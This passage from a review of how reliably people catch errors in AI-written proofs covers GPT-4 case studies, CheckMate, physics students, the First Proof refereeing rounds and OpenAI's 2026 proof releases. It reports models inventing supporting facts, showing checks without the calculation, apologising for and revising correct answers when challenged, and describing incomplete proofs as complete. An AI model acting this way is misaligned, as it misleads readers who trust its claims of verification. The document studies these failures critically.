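Hart and two other experts also had longer conversations with GPT-4. The other two were Wenda Li, who works on formal mathematics, in which a computer checks every step, and Timothy Gowers, who has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. These case studies show what specialists notice in a model's mathematics, but the three knew they were testing GPT-4 and chose questions to find its limits.

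Gowers noticed that when he asked for an example of something, GPT-4 usually gave the example first and then argued that it had the required properties. When the example was wrong, it typically came with a justification that "to a trained mathematician has very obvious flaws". He also observed that GPT-4 tended to ignore facts that didn't support its main conclusion and invent ones that did.

Some of GPT-4's checks left out the calculation. To show that a matrix squared to zero, for example, it wrote the matrix twice and then the zero matrix, without any of the multiplication. Gowers thought this added almost nothing to stating the result, and he wouldn't have wanted the details of such an easy calculation anyway. But a less experienced reader may take a line like this as evidence that the model has verified the claim.

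Hart found that GPT-4 often failed at school algebra rather than at the deeper mathematics. One problem was to show that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …))).

GPT-4 kept treating all the nested roots as equal. Working inwards shows that they differ. Squaring 3 gives 9 = 1 + 2 × 4, so the next root is 4. Squaring 4 gives 16 = 1 + 3 × 5, so the one after that is 5. Hart suggested this approach, and GPT-4 followed it but made algebraic and numerical errors every time.

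He also asked GPT-4 to prove the theorem about 1 + *a*ⁿ = 2ᵐ. In its first attempt, GPT-4 dropped a 1 while rearranging the equation. When he asked it to check its work, it apologised and produced a new proof, which now claimed outright that the term 2*kn* is divisible by 4. In Li's conversations, GPT-4 apologised when asked if it was sure, even though it had been correct. An apology therefore did not show that the original reply was wrong, and a revised proof needed as much checking as the first.

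Li's overall assessment was more favourable. After GPT-4 proved a standard result about probabilities for positive values of a number *k*, Li asked whether the proof still worked for particular values. GPT-4 answered correctly, recognising that the proof failed for a negative value. People can become less careful after a model answers one kind of question reliably, and Collins and colleagues caution against assuming that a model that does well in one area will do well in another.

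### Why CheckMate gives no miss rate

Researchers can't calculate a miss rate without knowing which replies were wrong. In CheckMate, the only correctness ratings covering all 261 exchanges came from the participants who had held them. Hart's corrections show that some participants accepted faulty mathematics, but the paper doesn't report how many did, or how many caught similar errors.

The study also can't show that low confidence made people easier to mislead, though that is likely. To test this, the researchers would have needed to look for missed errors among confident participants too. The confidence question was also about proving the whole theorem, while many messages asked about something narrower, such as a definition. Someone who can't prove a theorem might still be able to judge a reply about one of its terms. In the Palod experiment, by contrast, the researchers knew which answers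 were wrong and could compare people who recognised the problem with people who didn't.

Differences between groups of participants have the same weakness. GPT-4's average correctness rating was 5.65 in linear algebra and 3.15 in number theory, but each participant chose one topic, so different people rated each. The gap could be due to better replies in linear algebra, more lenient raters or both. Participants with less mathematical training also tended to rate replies more harshly. Collins and colleagues suggest that students who have just learned to write rigorous proofs may want every detail, while experienced mathematicians accept a sketch. They add that the groups may have differed in how carefully they checked.

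The researchers propose sending the conversations to outside graders. MathConverse is public, so others could do this too. Regrading would give the first real estimate of how often these participants missed errors, though only a rough one, because there were at most 25 of them.

### Physics students and a disguised sample solution

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, assessed the answers before showing them to students, so they knew where the errors were. The 102 participants, all first- and second-year physics students, each rated four answers to each of three questions. The survey attributed all the answers to ChatGPT, but the researchers had written one answer to each question, a correct and complete sample solution in the same style. The other three came from the version of ChatGPT available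 in January 2023, and every one was wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading.

The questions became progressively harder. Most of the students had seen the first, on rolling motion, with its solution a few weeks earlier. The second applied what they had recently learned about waves. The third was new to most of them: when you stir a glass of water with scraps of paper at the bottom and take out the spoon, why do the scraps collect in the middle? (Friction slows the water near the bottom, so the higher pressure at the edge pushes it inwards, and it carries the scraps along.)

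Before reading the answers to a question, students estimated how many points out of six they would score on it in an exam. They then rated each answer from very low to very high on five criteria. The researchers combined these ratings into one score for scientific accuracy and one for language.

Students saw little difference in language between ChatGPT's answers and the sample solution. They rated the sample solution highest for accuracy on the first two questions, but on the third they rated one of ChatGPT's answers just as highly. The gap in ratings between the sample solution and ChatGPT's answers was wider among students who thought they knew more about the question.

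The pattern fits the idea that students need to know the subject to avoid being misled by fluent writing, but other explanations are possible. Each level of difficulty had only one question, so the third set of ChatGPT answers may have contained a more convincing one. On the first question, students could recognise a solution they had already seen without evaluating the physics. Students' estimates of their exam scores are also only a rough measure of knowledge, since students often overestimate themselves. The researchers did not have students solve the questions first, partly because that would have influenced their ratings.

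The ratings can't be converted into a miss rate either, because students never had to accept or reject an answer. A student who rated a wrong answer "medium" for correctness may or may not have relied on it for homework. Students could also compare four answers to the same question, which probably made mistakes easier to notice, as in Kabir's experiment.

### Later grading of AI-written proofs

More recent projects have used people mainly to grade proofs so that researchers can compare models. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) describes the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 AI-written proofs for problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human graders judged 43% of the proofs correct. In one part of the collection, a model's final-answer accuracy poorly predicted the quality of its proofs.

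The CheckMate volunteers were looking for help with a theorem and rated the replies afterwards, whereas these graders' verdicts serve as the standard for judging the models. Any error a grader overlooks therefore becomes part of that standard. The proofs also differed from the CheckMate replies. According to *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), the models were told to explain every step, skip no calculations and use only well-known theorems, and were warned that unexplained steps would lower their grade. Chatbot users rarely give such instructions.

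*QEDBENCH* (2026) covers proofs at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, which is closer to the level of CheckMate's theorems. According to its introduction, models could by then solve high-school competition problems and were approaching gold-medal performance in some areas. The benchmark tests both the models that write proofs and the models that grade them. It also examines whether models keep to the definitions taught in a course or rely on advanced theorems from outside it. A student on that course may be unable to check a proof that relies on outside theorems, even if the proof is entirely correct.

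Human experts can also review errors that an AI has flagged. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the researchers, both with mathematical training, examined 29 proofs by Anthropic's model Opus that an AI judge had marked as wrong. They confirmed the error in 26 and found the other three proofs correct. The AI judge had marked those three wrong for omitting a case that appeared in a longer reference proof but wasn't part of the statement to be proved.

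The two experts received the judge's description of each supposed error along with the proof. Checking a described error is probably much easier than finding it, so their 26 confirmations are weak evidence of how many of those errors they would have caught on their own.

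## Reports from mathematicians checking AI-written research proofs

In 2026 AI companies and research teams released hundreds of proofs of statements that had no published proof, and mathematicians had to check whether they were sound. Most of these mathematicians were specialists reading new arguments, whereas the volunteers in CheckMate had asked about textbook theorems. The errors were natural rather than planted, so nobody knew in advance how many there were.

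### Ten unpublished problems

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set AI systems ten problems from their own research. The eleven mathematicians had already solved the problems but hadn't published the proofs. They released the problems on 5 February 2026, kept their solutions encrypted for about a week and let anyone post an attempt. They didn't formally grade the attempts.

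The team also tried publicly available models itself. These produced a confident proof for each of the ten problems, but only two proofs were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

OpenAI posted an unreleased model's attempts on 14 February, after the solutions came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* lists them as problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six, and the count fell to five, apparently excluding problem 2. The Sociable gives the two counts in the opposite order, but *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also describes an attempt that OpenAI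 first considered likely correct and reassessed after criticism from experts and the wider community.

So qualified people had probably missed an error in at least one proof. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* adds that the company used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs and, for some problems, had people choose the best of a few attempts. Choosing the most convincing attempt can favour errors that are hard to see, much as training on human ratings did in the study by Wen and colleagues.

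Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that Google's system Aletheia seemed to have solved six of the round's ten problems, though experts still disagreed about one of its proofs. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that the models had solved about eight of the ten between them while producing thousands of pages of "garbage". The errors were often hard to find, such as a published result cited as if it were stronger than it was, or a crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that readers were tempted to think, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

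That reaction may explain some of the missed errors. A referee who knows a colleague's usual mistakes can skim the parts of a proof where a competent person rarely makes mistakes, but in a model's proof those parts may contain errors.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to grade the results. Each of the ten new problems had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Four systems had 24 hours to solve all ten without help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were "harnesses", programs that call existing models many times and have them check one another's work.

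The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each proof to two or three referees, who put it in one of four categories:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining objections are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: a few errors that the writer could readily correct.
- *Major revisions*: a flaw in carrying out the strategy that would take significant work to repair.
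- *Reject*: no clear way to rescue the strategy.

Some referees asked where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The organisers told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the problem without anyone checking the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. An editorial board then read the reports and settled on one verdict per proof.

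| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because a technical failure left it without an answer to one problem. Momus also had technical trouble, which its developers say corrupted parts of its run.

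If the top two categories count as passes, 17 of the 39 proofs passed and 22 failed. At least four of the failed proofs included an explicit statement that they were incomplete, so a reader could reject them as full solutions without knowing any mathematics. Others were presented as stronger than they were, including an attempt at a problem about random processes that was described as a complete and unconditional proof but contained a serious error.

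### How the referees caught the errors

Some errors took much more knowledge to catch than others. The first page of a proof about fitting four-dimensional boxes into one another contained two false inequalities. A referee noticed that if both boxes grow by a factor *c*, one side of each inequality grows by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵. Doubling every length multiplies one side by 16 and the other by 32, so the inequality can't hold at every size. A claim that a cube's surface area is always a larger number than its volume fails in the same way. It is true when the sides have length 1 (6 against 1) and false when they have length 10 (600 against 1,000).

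ChatGPT's proof for the same problem attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and Guth's paper didn't contain it. All three referees caught this. Someone outside the field could have caught it too by opening the paper, but most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source.

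The error in the problem about random processes was much harder to see. The question was whether an equation with random disturbances can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT cited a result as true for every starting state when it is true only for *almost* every one. In mathematics, "almost every" allows exceptions. For example, almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational, but ½ isn't. The proof needed the result to hold without exceptions, and ChatGPT had called this step the "key point". Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

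Across the 39 proofs, referees repeatedly found that the systems had worked through the routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest step, sometimes by calling it a standard argument. A reader who checks only a few lines could easily miss this, because most of the lines are fine. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team gives a possible reason in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). On some of the problems that no system solved, the systems seemed to lack one critical idea that the human solution used to close the last gap.

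Missing citations also made checking harder. Several proofs of a theorem about Möbius bands reused the phrasing, terminology and letter labels of a published paper, and two of them did not cite it. In another proof, some results described as "standard" came from recent papers. A referee then has to find the source before checking whether it supports the step.

### Where the referees disagreed

Most of the disagreements between referees that Abouzaid and colleagues describe were about how serious a problem was. For one proof in computability theory, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other chose "minor revisions", mainly because of the proof's wording. For ChatGPT's proof about operator algebras, all three referees recommended major revisions, but one placed it between major revisions and rejection.

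The longest debate concerned a ProofCouncil proof about matroids, which are abstract versions of independence in geometry. The proof relied on a "fact" for which it cited two works, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time on how to prove it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to call for major revisions or reject the paper, and the board rejected it.

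All of these referees noticed the gap. Their agreement is less informative about errors they all missed, because they worked in the same building and could ask one another mathematical questions, though only for clarification. A pass is also weaker evidence than a rejection, since it means that two or three people found nothing serious, while a rejection usually rests on a specific flaw that others can confirm. One referee who judged a proof technically flawless warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

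*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) already uses these reports as an answer key for testing AI systems that check proofs. If a system found a real error that the referees had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm.

### A penalty for wrong proofs

For the third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer. Thirty reviewers again graded anonymised proofs of ten new problems. They scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

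ProofCouncil got nine of the ten right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven. MerLean, another academic harness, got four. Humanize, which ran on a model that anyone can download, got none. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Readers had two wrong proofs to catch from Siege and three from GPT-6 Astra. A larger share of Siege's submitted proofs were wrong (40% against 30%), but that difference means little with so few proofs.

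*From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that "correct" here includes proofs with minor, easily fixed errors. It also advises against pooling the two graded rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The improvement since June is therefore only a rough guide to how fast errors are becoming rarer.

### A false claim in a document Buzzard had read

In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes how he missed an error. He helps maintain the main library for Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In July 2026 he wanted a Lean version of a theory he needed for his work on Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave some classic papers to two AI systems, Fable and ChatGPT, and had them write an exposition of the theory in ordinary mathematical language.

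Buzzard read the document without noticing anything wrong and passed it to a team called Logos, whose tool he was about to try at a workshop. The next day the team told him that one claim was false and that they had an explicit counterexample. The AI systems had misdescribed a standard construction. Buzzard confirmed the mistake and corrected the document.

Buzzard knew the subject well, and the faulty passage described something familiar. His case resembles that of experienced CheckMate participants who read theorems as they remembered them, although he doesn't explain why he missed the claim. The account omits the document's length and how carefully he had read it.

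He was struck by the form of the objection. When an AI replies "I don't quite follow this argument", the reader has to work out who is confused. A counterexample shows that the argument is wrong, and a reader can often check it far faster than the argument itself. Fok and Weld recommend this kind of output.

### A reversed condition that was never there

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science. An internal model produced the arguments, but OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI accepts responsibility for their correctness. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of these proofs. An early audit had reported a reversed condition in one proof, about quantum information.

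The condition required the average probability of failure to exceed a threshold. The manuscript marks failure with a bar over a letter, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the auditors read a condition about the probability of success. Their objection was sensible for that formula, and a counterexample to it could even be built. They withdrew the objection when they looked at the typeset page and found the bar.

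The audit's finding was therefore a false alarm. Anyone who gives extracted text to an AI checker risks the same error, because losing a single mark during extraction can make a true statement false.

Sienicki and Sienicki report no confirmed error in any of the ten main results, but are careful about how much this establishes. Some assessors reworked constants and individual steps, while others looked mainly at the structure of the argument. Two assessors found no error in a geometry proof, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check. The audit classifies such a case as "verification incomplete", a category the user studies didn't need because their researchers already knew which answers were wrong.

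### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It warned that unformalised results might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two borrowed from it. OpenAI revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and updating a citation.

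It isn't clear who found the sign error. Infobae's October article suggests that OpenAI did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

A sign error, such as subtracting a quantity that should have been added, can make two terms cancel when they should reinforce each other. Such errors are easy to overlook in a long calculation, and here a single one invalidated three manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes another case where one paper's correctness depends on others. The proof of one of the most important results, about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed. A mathematician who checks only that paper won't catch a mistake in the other two results.

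Dividing 3 by 722 doesn't give an error rate, because few people could have read more than a small part of the collection within a day. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming, and OpenAI's guide to the collection is about 40 pages long.

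Readers who opened the papers had mixed opinions of them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted such papers if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A reader who gives up on a proof because it is too hard to understand hasn't accepted it, but any errors in it remain undetected.

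### What a computer check settles

About 42% of the main results in the October release came with Lean proofs. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. Lean checks every step, including those a human reader might skip because they are tired or the conclusion sounds familiar, so a complete Lean proof would not contain the kind of sign error that invalidated the three manuscripts.

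Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. In the invented arithmetic problem, the baker sold half of her *remaining* rolls in the afternoon. If a programmer encoded this as half of *all* her rolls, Lean would still accept a proof that she had 48 left. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

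A formal proof may also assume other results without proving them. In May 2026 a company formalised an AI-written counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, but assumed a theorem whose proof takes more than 100 pages. In 2025 formalising the theory behind that theorem had seemed like a fantasy to Buzzard. But in June 2026, after writing 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, an OpenAI model produced a version of the counterexample that assumed only the axioms of mathematics.

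Mathematicians can check a long Lean proof without reading all of it. In July a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written paper about a question from the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. Grothendieck had asked whether a similar rule holds for more general objects called group schemes, and the paper contained a counterexample. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean proof. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file. In under five minutes he confirmed that the statement used only definitions from the standard library, that it did describe a counterexample, and that Lean accepted the proof.

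That kind of check doesn't examine the written paper. On 8 September, OpenAI released its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with a Lean proof and a 166-page manuscript. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but struggled to learn anything from it. Four weeks after the release, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof didn't match the manuscript. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the manuscript's. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Readers who trusted the manuscript because of the Lean certificate were relying on a check of a different argument.

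### Errors that leave no record

These reports include only errors that somebody found, so they leave out any that remain in proofs people regard as sound. The known misses are also a haphazard sample. Buzzard wrote about his because an AI exposed it and he thought the episode worth sharing, but other mathematicians may have no reason to publicise theirs.

It is also hard to know how many proofs people read, and how thoroughly, except in the graded rounds of First Proof, so a collection with few reported errors might be very reliable or mostly unread. A fairer estimate would come from choosing proofs at random, giving each to several specialists who don't confer, and comparing what they find. If two specialists each catch 20 errors and 16 are the same, each has probably found about 80% of the errors that careful reading can reveal. If only five are the same, together they have probably missed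 most of the errors. Because specialists may all overlook the same difficult errors, this method would tend to underestimate how many remain.

Human mathematicians make mistakes too. Buzzard turned to Lean in 2017 because he no longer trusted many of his colleagues on technical details, and Leech and colleagues describe repairs like those to the 14 October manuscripts as normal in research mathematics. In First Proof's second round, a specialist had to check each human solution before the competition, and the authors revised some in response. The referees then graded only AI-written proofs. To learn whether readers miss more errors in AI-written proofs than in human ones, the organisers would have to mix both kinds and hide which was which, but the distinctive writing style of current models would make the source difficult to hide.
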